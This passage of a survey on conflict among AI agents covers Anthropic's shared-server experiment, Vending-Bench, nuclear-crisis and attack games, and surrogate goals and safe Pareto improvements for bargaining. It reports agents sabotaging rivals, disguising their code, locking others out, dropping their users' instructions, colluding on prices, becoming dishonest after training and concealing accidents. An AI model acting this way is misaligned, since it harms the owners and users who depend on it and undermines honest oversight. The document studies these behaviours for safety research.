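*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) studies a conflict like one that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model worked on one server that ran a Python program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite the program in a different language, so they could not all succeed. At the start, none had any information that the others were there. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

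An agent in this position might install its version of the program and soon find it replaced. Whichever model Anthropic used, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, though the others could simply have had different instructions. They began to protect their own work and sabotage everyone else's, and their methods became more aggressive as the conflict went on. They disabled each other's accounts, kept shutting down each other's programs, and disguised their own code to look harmless or like another agent's.

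This resembles the spiral model, but misunderstanding was only part of the problem. The instructions were incompatible, so the three agents could not all have finished their tasks even with a full explanation. They could only have learned from it that at least one of them had to give way or that a person had to decide.

The set-up also gave agents an incentive to act first, because an agent with full control of the server could lock the others out before they locked it out. Fearon thought that an advantage to acting first makes settlements harder to reach. One agent, based on the model Mythos Preview, considered a lockout and called it "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but worried that the alternative was an endless struggle that would make the server unusable. Owners could remove much of this incentive by not giving every agent full control of a shared server.

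Anthropic sorted the episodes into four groups by outcome. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The remaining episodes were still unsettled after four hours.

Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98 percent). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic says this was because these models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Agents that made peace usually recognised that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. Many then removed their malicious code, explained the conflict in notes to the others and asked a human to step in. Some also apologised, including an Opus 4.8 agent that wrote "I behaved badly with the cloaked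 daemon", referring to a hidden background program.

### Truces that began with a lockout

The 98 percent figure describes only how the episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then gave the others their access back and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces. It adds that Mythos-class models often locked the other agents out before settling, and that more capable models can take forceful action sooner.

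The reversals are encouraging in one way, because these agents reopened the dispute after locking out their rivals. They had little left to fear from those rivals, so bargaining theory gives them no obvious reason to do this. But on a server with real customers, the damage might already have happened by then. The locked-out agents also had to rely on the winner's goodwill, which an agent with a different model or different instructions might not show.

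All three agents in each episode were copies of one model. Copies may find it easier to guess each other's motives, but they may all overreact in the same way. Anthropic found signs of such uniformity in its other experiments. When it asked agents to build a computer game together, 18 out of 30 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Mythos 5's success with copies of itself is therefore weak evidence about how it would deal with an older model or one from another company.

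Most of the behaviour that Anthropic describes is sabotage rather than threats. An agent that disables a rival's account does not need the rival to comply, so it has no reason to make a demand or persuade anyone that it will follow through on a threat. The experiment provides good evidence that agents can escalate a conflict nobody wanted, but much less evidence about whether they would try extortion or give in to it.

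### Settling the matter with a contest

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents proposed and ran a tournament that compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner took over the project. Like a lottery over an indivisible prize, a tournament gives one side everything but spares every side the losses from a fight. Powell noted that the loser of a lottery can still choose to fight. The losing agents could have done the same, but they gave way.

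The agents still had to agree on what to measure. In one episode, the agent working in the language Rust expected Rust to win a performance comparison. It described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that the others would accept as neutral. It also reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Several reasonable measures were available and each might favour a different agent, which is much the same problem that Stastny and colleagues found with principles of fairness. The other two agents agreed to the Rust agent's terms.

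A tournament leaves the owners with a working server, but the two losing agents stopped following their users' instructions under a procedure the agents had devised themselves. Anthropic presents this as part of a wider tension between giving agents autonomy and keeping control over them. An owner who expected to lose such contests might also want an agent that refuses to enter them, and if enough owners did, the contests would stop working.

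### Rivals in a market

Agents that run businesses compete for customers even when nobody has given them incompatible tasks. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Andon Labs instructs the model to do whatever it takes to maximize its bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents each run a machine at the same location, according to Futurism.

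In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was better behaved than Opus 4.7 but worse at business. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and in one run paid more than $9,000 for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In the Arena, Opus 4.8 charged far more than its competitors for a Coke and refused to lower the price even after it stopped selling any.

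A change in training may explain both the better conduct and the worse results. According to *Anthropic Deleted Something From Opus 4.8. That Deletion Is the Whole Story*, a commentary on the release, Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 to be better at business tasks and more robust against hostile agents. The commentary says Anthropic removed this training after discovering that it had accidentally made the model dishonest. *New Claude Opus 4.8*, notes on the same release, says only that Anthropic changed the training. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 had substantially lower rates of misaligned behaviour, such as deception, than Opus 4.7.

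Two versions of a model usually differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one part of their training. The explanation is still plausible, because a trader that learns to doubt a supplier's claims and hide how much it is willing to pay is learning skills that also help it cheat. Like the results of Weis and colleagues, the explanation suggests that training an agent to resist exploitation can make it a worse partner.

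Agents also differ in how easily others can fool them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might be unreliable, but it could have caught the liar by comparing overlapping reports. On a route-choosing task, Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent accuracy even when the source lied often, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. An agent that cannot spot repeated lies would probably have trouble recognising a bluff too. Mythos 5 also nearly always ended the server conflict with a truce, so resisting deception need not make an agent more hostile.

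In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reported that a later model, Claude Fable 5, misbehaved in another way. It colluded with competitors on prices and often tried to rationalize it. An offer to fix prices is not a threat, because a rival that refuses is no worse off than before. Fable 5 started every cartel in the first comparison, but that comparison had only five runs, so Andon Labs added 24 more.

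The instruction to do whatever it takes invites such behaviour. Fable 5 also seems to have treated the setting as a simulation in which no real competitor would suffer. In one run it rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later proposed it. It might behave better with real customers and ordinary instructions. But real owners may well tell their agents to maximize profit, and an agent that breaks its own stated rule in a simulation might do the same outside one.

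### A nuclear crisis with three models

The first studies of language models in international crises found that the models tended to escalate. Rivera and colleagues observed this in several models in 2024, using simplified conflict scenarios. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. AI companies have since replaced those models several times. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, also objects that earlier studies typically used single decisions or simplified payoffs, so reputations could not develop.

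He therefore designed a longer game for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. It played six games against each rival and one against itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total. In every turn, each leader announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's announcement and action only afterwards.

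The table shows how many times each model reached each of four levels of escalation. Each model has a total of 14, because its game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

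In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use on Payne's scale. The number of games with actual nuclear use may be slightly lower, because the scale ranks threats to destroy cities above tactical strikes. Three times, a player made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

In Payne's simulation, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorized acts. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

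No model used any of the eight options for making concessions, the smallest of which was a symbolic gesture. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, in about 7 percent of their choices. Payne calls the result "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have made surrender hard to learn, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

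The rules of the game may also explain the high rate of nuclear use. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so no settlement could have been better for both than fighting. A nuclear exchange weakened a player's forces, but territory still decided the winner. The scenarios also gave players reasons not to back down. In one, allies would defect if a leader appeared weak, and in another, the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". The high rate of nuclear use is therefore weak evidence of what these models would advise a government that could lose its own cities. The differences between the models are more informative, because all three played by the same rules.

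### Whether the threats worked

The tournament tested threats directly. Payne counted 285 statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent reduced its level of escalation in the next turn after 77 of them (27 percent) and kept or raised it after the other 208.

Payne concludes that the threats failed more often than they worked, but these figures are hard to interpret. Many threats are meant to stop an opponent from going further. If a leader threatens to retaliate against any new advance and the opponent stays where it is, the threat may have worked, yet his method counts it as a failure. It would also help to know how often opponents backed down without being threatened. A rate of 10 percent would mean the threats were quite effective, while at 40 percent they may have made matters worse.

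GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, nearly one per turn, and often did less than it had threatened. Claude made only 34 and was more likely to follow through. Opponents backed down after 29 percent of Claude's threats and 27 percent of GPT-5.2's, although game theory would predict that Claude's worked better. With so few threats from Claude, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

After any nuclear-level action, including mere signalling, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. For actions at the level of tactical use or above, Payne reports 18 percent in one part of the paper and 4 out of 28 cases (14 percent) in another.

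Threats did not always prevent nuclear use, even when both sides believed them. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, but they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This fits the idea that credibility makes an agent predictable without making it peaceful, but Payne reports only one game of each pairing, and the two games used different scenarios.

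Some models tried to use their reputations. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but at nuclear levels it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini called its own unpredictability a strategic asset, which resembles Schelling's argument that seeming irrational can help someone making a threat. It did what it had announced only half the time and won 4 of its 12 games against the other models, the fewest of the three.

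GPT-5.2 surprised its opponents in a different way. In one game, where its government would fall if it lost, it showed restraint for 18 turns and repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, so Gemini decided that it was bluffing. In turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered the strikes that an accident turned into all-out war. It may not have planned to deceive Gemini, but its behaviour in calmer turns, which Gemini had relied on, was a poor guide to what it would do when it was about to lose.

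### Accidents and acting

In 18 of the 21 games, accidents made moves go further than the players intended. The simulation privately told the player whose move it was, and the prompts encouraged that player to consider telling the opponent, but none of the models did. Some planned to benefit from looking more reckless than they were, while their opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. Admitting to an accident might not have helped, because a deliberate attacker could have made the same excuse, but an agent that never tries to explain its accidents is dangerous in a crisis where they are a real risk.

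Some of the aggression in these games may be role-play. Payne gave each leader a personality loosely inspired by the Cold War. He described one, Premier Beta, as unpredictable, dramatic and highly tolerant of risk, with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini played Beta, it repeated this phrase from its character description to explain its choices, so its reasoning is poor evidence of what it would do without an assigned character.

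Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive habits in both roles. This is a good argument that the models differ, but they could still have been acting, since two actors can play the same part differently.

### What a deadline changes

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when the scenario had no deadline, and won six out of eight when it had one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one case out of six without a deadline, and in all eight with a deadline. As time ran out in one of the games with a deadline, it reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover". A leader in the final turn has no reason to fear what the opponent will do next, as in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

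Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, which rewards answers that human raters like, taught GPT-5.2 a restraint that pressure can override. He acknowledges that he cannot test this from outside the company. He also cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them, which included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Either story might have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive without a time limit.

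### Attack or wait

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) avoids this problem by using a much simpler game and changing one feature at a time. In each period, agents chose between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended as soon as anyone attacked, or after ten periods if no one did. From best to worst, the outcomes for each agent were attacking while the other did nothing, peace, both attacking, and doing nothing while the other attacked. This is the same order as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

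Chupilkin used GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, and every agent in a game ran on the same model. In the basic version, two agents played without knowing how long the game would last. The other three versions added a third agent, told the two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or let them send each other messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total.

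| Version | Games with an attack, out of 80 | Attacks in the first period | Attacks by more than one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52 | 51 | 27 |
| Three agents | 65 | 59 | 51 |
| Known length | 80 | 60 | 52 |
| Messages | 34 | 33 | 7 |

Knowing the length of the game had the largest effect. When agents knew the game was limited to ten periods, every game ended in an attack, and three quarters of the attacks came in the first period. Some agents explained their choice by backward induction, as in Selten's chain-store game. The other versions had the same limit, but the agents didn't know about it. Because the story and payoffs were also held constant, this is stronger evidence than Payne's that a known end encourages language models to attack.

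Adding a third agent raised the share of games with an attack from 65 to 81 percent. Some increase was likely because more agents could attack. If each agent had been as likely to attack as before and had decided independently, the share would have risen to about 71 percent. Sonnet accounts for most of the remaining increase. It never attacked in the basic version, but 6 of its 20 games with three agents ended in an attack.

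Allowing messages reduced the share of games with an attack to 42.5 percent. Chupilkin argues that messages helped the agents build trust and agree on informal rules. But the agents could not read each other's messages until the second period, and almost all of the difference had appeared by then. In the first period, there were attacks in 51 of the basic games and only 33 of the games with messages. Of the games that survived the first period, 28 of 29 stayed peaceful without messages and 46 of 47 with them. The agents therefore seem to have become less aggressive because they knew they could communicate, or because the prompt mentioned communication, and what they read seems to have had little further effect.

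The prompt ranks the four outcomes, but it also leaves out how much better one is than another and whether the benefits of peace add up from one period to the next. Attacking is better whatever the other agent does if the benefits don't add up, but if they do, a long peace could be worth far more than a successful attack. GPT-5 wrote about avoiding the worst payoff, while Sonnet wrote about "an ongoing stream" of good outcomes. Across all four versions, 96 percent of GPT-5's games and 32.5 percent of Sonnet's ended in an attack, and part of that gap may come from different readings of the same instructions.

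The two studies also rank the companies' models differently. In Chupilkin's games, Sonnet was the most peaceful model and GPT-5 the most aggressive. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude Sonnet 4 beat every rival by escalating, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost. The studies did not use exactly the same models, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that one test can show how aggressive a model is in general.

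Agents in Chupilkin's game have few ways to threaten each other, because an attack ends the game before anyone can retaliate. Some GPT-5 agents used their messages to propose a rule against surprise attacks, under which an agent that wanted to stop cooperating would first announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND". If both agents followed the rule, neither would have to attack out of fear that the other was about to. But nothing enforced it, and an agent that attacked without warning while the other waited would get the best outcome in the game.

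## Surrogate goals and other safe Pareto improvements

Making conflict less harmful can tempt agents to risk it more often, as milder punishment did in the demand game. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this because the agents still bargain as if conflict were as harmful as before, but if bargaining fails, the outcome is less harmful. A Pareto improvement leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this is true whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used.

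One safe Pareto improvement is a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats toward something the agent does not otherwise care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann coined the name in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* in 2017.

### Threatening to burn money

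Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine a threat against an AI agent that makes decisions for Bob's business. Alice says she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Suppose the ads would cost Bob $400, his agent gives in 60 percent of the time, and Alice carries out her threat half the time it refuses. She runs the ads 20 percent of the time, so they cost Bob $80 on average.

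Bob now makes his agent consider it just as bad for Alice to burn $100 as to spend it on the ads, and he tells her this. She can then threaten to burn the money instead.

| | Alice threatens to run ads | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's agent gives in | 60% | 60% |
| Alice carries out the threat | 20% | 20% |
| Alice's average cost of carrying it out | $20 | $20 |
| Bob's average harm from carried-out threats | $80 | $0 |

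Bob still leaves the market 60 percent of the time, so the surrogate goal does not make extortion less profitable. It removes only the harm that follows a refusal. Baumann thinks this could matter a great deal for powerful AI systems. If a system has learned what people care about, the most effective threat against it might be to kill people.

### What has to stay equal

Burning the money has to cost Alice as much as running the ads. If it costs less, threatening Bob becomes more attractive than before, and if it costs more, she will keep threatening to run the ads. Baumann adds that threateners might harm something Bob really cares about to punish him for any change that makes threats less profitable. A policy of never giving in carries this risk, but a surrogate goal that leaves Alice no worse off gives her no reason to object.

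Bob may not know what each threat would cost Alice. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem. Suppose the ads might also do $50 of damage to Alice's reputation, and only she knows whether they would. Then no single dollar amount in the surrogate goal is right for both cases. If Bob's agent minds her burning $100, and the ads would damage her reputation, she gets a cheaper threat than she had before. If it minds only her burning $150, and the ads would not damage her reputation, she will stick to the ads.

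The agent also has to give in equally often to both threats. But if both threats earn Alice the same amount, she has no reason to prefer burning money and may still threaten to run the ads. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. Suppose Bob's departure is worth $200 to Alice. Threatening to burn money then earns her 0.6 × 200 − 0.2 × 100 = $100 on average. If the agent gives in to threats about ads only 55 percent of the time, those earn her $87.50, so she should threaten to burn money. If she threatens to run the ads anyway, she will run them 22.5 percent of the time, and Bob's average loss will rise from $80 to $90.

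Alice could also threaten both to burn money and to run the ads, to put more pressure on Bob. Baumann therefore prefers surrogate goals without an upper limit. If Bob's agent minds $200 burned twice as much as $100, Alice can raise the stakes by threatening to burn more money instead of adding the ads. Another problem arises if the ads would also hurt Bob's business partner. Alice can then put pressure on both men by threatening to run the ads, but only on Bob by threatening to burn money, unless the partner's agent has a matching surrogate goal.

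Finally, Alice has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. If she doesn't, she will threaten to run the ads, but Bob will be no worse off than before, as long as his agent responds to that threat as it used to. Once the agent has the surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide that goal, since revealing it invites threats. Bob should therefore announce the change before he makes it.

The agent might also want to remove the goal, or protect it by adding a second surrogate goal. Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea but thought this instability made it unworkable. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes. He adds that an agent with an updateless decision theory would not need to change its goals, because it could adopt a policy of responding to threats to burn money as if it cared about them.

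The surrogate goal should make no difference when nobody is making threats. Bob doesn't want his agent to put effort into stopping strangers from burning banknotes. One solution is to make the goal the prevention of something that almost never happens, such as Baumann's example of the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Another is a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat, but the agent then has to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, and that distinction again depends on the default.

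Baumann also considers a surrogate goal whose violation would please the agent's owner. Suppose Bob's agent were averse to Alice giving $100 to Bob's favourite charity. If Alice threatened to donate and the agent didn't give in, carrying out her threat would do some good. Baumann thinks this version is particularly brittle.

### The general definition

DiGiovanni and colleagues define safe Pareto improvements more generally. Let p be a strategy profile, which lists one strategy for each player, and let Uᵢ(p) be player i's payoff when everyone follows it. A transformation f replaces each player's strategy with another. It is a safe Pareto improvement if

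Uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ Uᵢ(p) for every player i and every profile p,

and if at least one player does strictly better under at least one profile. The payoffs reflect what the owners originally cared about, so money that Alice burns does not count as a loss to Bob.

The condition has to hold for every p, which rules out many sensible agreements. For instance, an agreement to split a prize of 100 equally is not safe, because an agent that would otherwise have got 60 loses 10. The advantage of such a strict condition is that nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone or agree on what is fair.

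### Two countries and a desert

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country can demand the desert or yield it, with or without an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia yields, armed | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia yields, unarmed |
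|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland yields, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland demands, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each does better with an army whatever the other does. By default, both will be armed, so they face the game of Chicken in the top left corner of the table. Each government hands the decision to a delegate, whom it trusts to play well but whose choice it can't predict. The two delegates may end up in a war in which each country loses 3.

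The governments can do better by jointly giving their delegates two instructions. The delegates may not raise an army, and if both demand the desert, they must treat this as being as bad as war. The delegates then face this game:

| | Bobbesia's delegate demands | Bobbesia's delegate yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland's delegate demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland's delegate yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

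These are the same numbers as in the top left corner of the first table, so the delegates should demand or yield just as they would have with armies. If they would have gone to war, both now demand the desert unarmed, which actually gives each country 1 instead of −3. The other outcomes are worth the same as before. In the equilibrium where both delegates choose at random, each demands the desert one time in four, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

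Banning armies would not be enough, because without the second instruction, each delegate would do best to demand the desert, and each country would get 1. A country whose rival would have yielded by default would then be worse off, since it would otherwise have got 2.

Each government makes its instructions conditional on the other giving the same ones, because otherwise the other could send an army against an unarmed country. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that programs that read each other's code can implement any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, as long as each player's default payoff is no lower than its threat point.

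Their argument relies on two assumptions about how delegates play. The first is that a delegate never chooses an action if another is better whatever the other side does, and that removing the worse action doesn't change how the delegate plays otherwise. This assumption may be false if delegates can make commitments of their own. The second is that delegates play two games with the same structure in the same way, even if the actions have different names or the payoffs are on different scales. This is doubtful when context affects people's choices. A delegate might feel freer to demand the desert when no soldiers are involved, even if the government's payment for a clash is just as low. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the second assumption may not apply to games where such context matters.

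A surrogate goal is simpler in that only Bob has to change his agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such improvements unilateral and give an example with two robots. Each robot chooses one of two projects, and they work best if they choose the same one. The first robot can also steal from a resource that the second manages, and the second can restrict access to it. By default, the first steals and the second restricts access, which slows both down.

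The first owner forbids her robot to steal and makes it value the projects exactly as it would have while stealing. The second robot no longer needs to restrict access. The first owner's payoff is listed first.

| Projects chosen | By default | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose project 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| First robot chooses 1, second chooses 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| First robot chooses 2, second chooses 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
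| Both choose project 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Whichever projects the robots would have chosen, both owners gain.

Such improvements may be difficult to find in large games. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, under their assumptions, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

### Simulated wars and renegotiation

Agents can also keep their goals and change only what happens when bargaining fails. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes agents that bargain as they otherwise would, but honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Clifton similarly suggests a lottery with odds set by a war simulator. The Center lists single combat as one historical precedent, though it notes important differences.

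DiGiovanni and colleagues turned this idea into a program that renegotiates. It contains a default program, which is whatever its owner would have submitted anyway. When it meets another program, it follows these steps:

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default.
2. It works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If the result is wasteful, it looks up which better outcome its owner would accept instead.
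4. If the other program would accept the same outcome, both carry it out. Otherwise, both do what their defaults would have done.

In the earlier meeting example, two such programs could replace a missed meeting with the third time slot, which gives each owner a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

The programs may still disagree about which better outcome to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution. They proved that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate to a particular minimum, which gives each player the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are the first two slots. The lowest payoff either owner gets from them is 1, so each is sure of at least 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains the guarantee as leaving no agent worse off than if it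 had fully conceded to the other's demands.

Suppose Alice and Bob used such programs in the button example, and her only possible demand was $1,000. Bob would have $9,000 if he conceded, and Alice would have $10,000 if she did. If bargaining failed, they would have at least those amounts, instead of $0 for Bob and $9,500 for Alice. They could still lose the other $1,000 if they failed to agree on who should have it. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that no higher minimum is guaranteed in general. The guarantee also depends on how much each side can demand. It would not protect Bob if Alice demanded all his money, because he would have nothing whether he conceded or she pressed the button.

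### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation both require Alice to know how Bob's agent makes decisions, which may be impossible if it is a neural network or a person. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore looked for safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises about what the players will do. Others can watch the game to check that the promises are kept, so a court or the threat of a bad reputation could enforce them.

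In disarmament, players promise not to use certain actions. In a token game, players promise what they will do in the real game for each possible result of the token game, then play the token game, which has no consequences of its own.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate token games with two countries that dispute a sea passage newly opened by melting ice. Each can claim either the disputed part or the whole passage, including the other's waters, and can make its claim by sending its navy or by announcing it. Each does better by claiming only the disputed part, whatever the other does, so by default they play Chicken over whether to send their navies. Each might expect to win and get a payoff of 5, but no fixed agreement could give them 5 each, because the highest total available is 7.

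Instead, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time.

| What they write | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First writes "navy", second writes "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both write "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2, so the countries' incentives are unchanged. The improvement comes from outcomes that they would never reach by default. If both claim the whole passage, one with its navy and the other by announcement, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. In the middle row, the countries have promised to hold a lottery that gives this outcome two times in three and the reverse one time in three, for average payoffs of 5 and 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 for the last row, but their rule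 gives −4.

The countries could produce that −4 by tossing a coin to choose between a naval war and joint control of the passage, but they would have to fight the war if the coin landed that way. This token game makes a clash less harmful on average without removing the risk of real fighting.

In a default-conditional commitment, players prove what they would have done by default and promise to act on that information. This resembles renegotiation and is powerful because the players can replace any wasteful result, but they may struggle to prove what they would have done.

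Sauerberg and Oesterheld also worked out how hard it is to tell whether each kind of promise can produce a safe Pareto improvement.

| Kind of promise | How hard it is to tell whether an improvement exists |
|---|---|
| Disarmament | NP-complete |
| Token game whose results can stand for lotteries | Fast, even for large games |
| Token game whose results each stand for one real outcome | Fast if the number of players is fixed, slower otherwise |
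| One player acts on its own default | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| All players act on everyone's defaults | Easy, because one exists whenever the default game has a wasteful outcome |

Even checking whether a particular disarmament plan is safe is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same pattern of connections, which no known method can do quickly in every case.

### Adding payments and bets

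Most of these methods need an outcome that players would never reach by default, so they cannot help in an ordinary game of Chicken with two options. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that token games can sometimes help if the players can also pay each other. In the paper's example, the first driver gains slightly more from winning.

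| | Second dares | Second swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First dares | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| First swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If the first driver's token is "swerve" and the second's is "dare", the drivers have promised to do the opposite in reality. This gives them 6 and 1, and the first then pays the second 4, so they end up with 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5. Similar promises change the payoffs from −9, −9 to −6, −9 and from 3, 3 to 3.6, 3. The first driver gains in every outcome except the one she likes best, while the second always gets the same as before. No other token game with payments can give either driver more in any outcome.

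If the winner gets 5 whichever driver it is, payments alone don't help. The drivers' total is then 6 in every outcome except a crash, when it is −18. But they can sell an outside bettor a promise that if both tokens say "dare", they will avoid the crash in reality, collect their total of 6, and pay the bettor 24. This would leave each driver with −9, as if they had crashed. A bettor who expects each driver to dare one time in six should be willing to pay up to 24/36, or two thirds, for the promise. If the bettor pays that much and the drivers split it equally, each gains one third in every outcome. Their average total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the highest total the game allows.

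Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that this method works whenever some default outcome has a total below the highest possible, as long as a bettor thinks that outcome might happen and will pay something for the chance. Because a bettor who profits from clashes would have a reason to provoke them, Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the bettor cannot influence the players. They also hide the price until after the game, since the players could infer from a high price that the bettor expects a clash.

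Players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff. They may need to because a token game has to keep the structure of the original game exactly, and sometimes the only available outcome would break that structure by giving a player too much.

### How often an improvement exists

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 350,000 two-player games with between three and nine actions per player. They drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1. The last column of this table gives the total number of games in which both players could gain.

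| Method | An improvement exists | Both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Changing delegates' goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Changing delegates' goals, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with destruction of payoff | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments have by far the highest figure in the first column, but in most of those games only one player can gain. The other loses nothing by agreeing, but has no reason to accept even a small loss or risk. If both players have to gain, token games with payments do only slightly better than changing the delegates' goals and allowing payments.

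The percentages are useful for comparing methods but are a poor guide to real disputes, whose payoffs are not random. War, for example, is usually bad for both sides, while in these games an outcome that is terrible for one player is as likely as not to be good for the other. The experiment also did not include outside bettors or default-conditional commitments, which work in a much wider range of games.

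Payments also give the players more to argue about, because each player may prefer a different improvement. This happened in 8.4 percent of games when the players could use token games with payments, but in only 0.2 percent when they could change their delegates' goals without payments. In those cases, if one player got its favourite improvement, the other got on average 9 percent of its maximum possible gain when using token games with payments, and 46 percent when changing goals. Under Nash's bargaining solution, the players got on average 62 percent of their maximum gains with token games and payments, and 82 percent with changed goals. But to divide the gains that way, they would have to agree on a bargaining rule.

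## Whether agents would adopt safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement leaves every party at least as well off as its original strategy would have. But the parties may choose different original strategies if they know that a failed negotiation will do less harm. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes three ways an agent could lose by taking part. The other side might also take part and bargain harder, it might stay out and bargain harder, or the two sides might insist on different improvements.

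### Bargaining harder because conflict is cheaper

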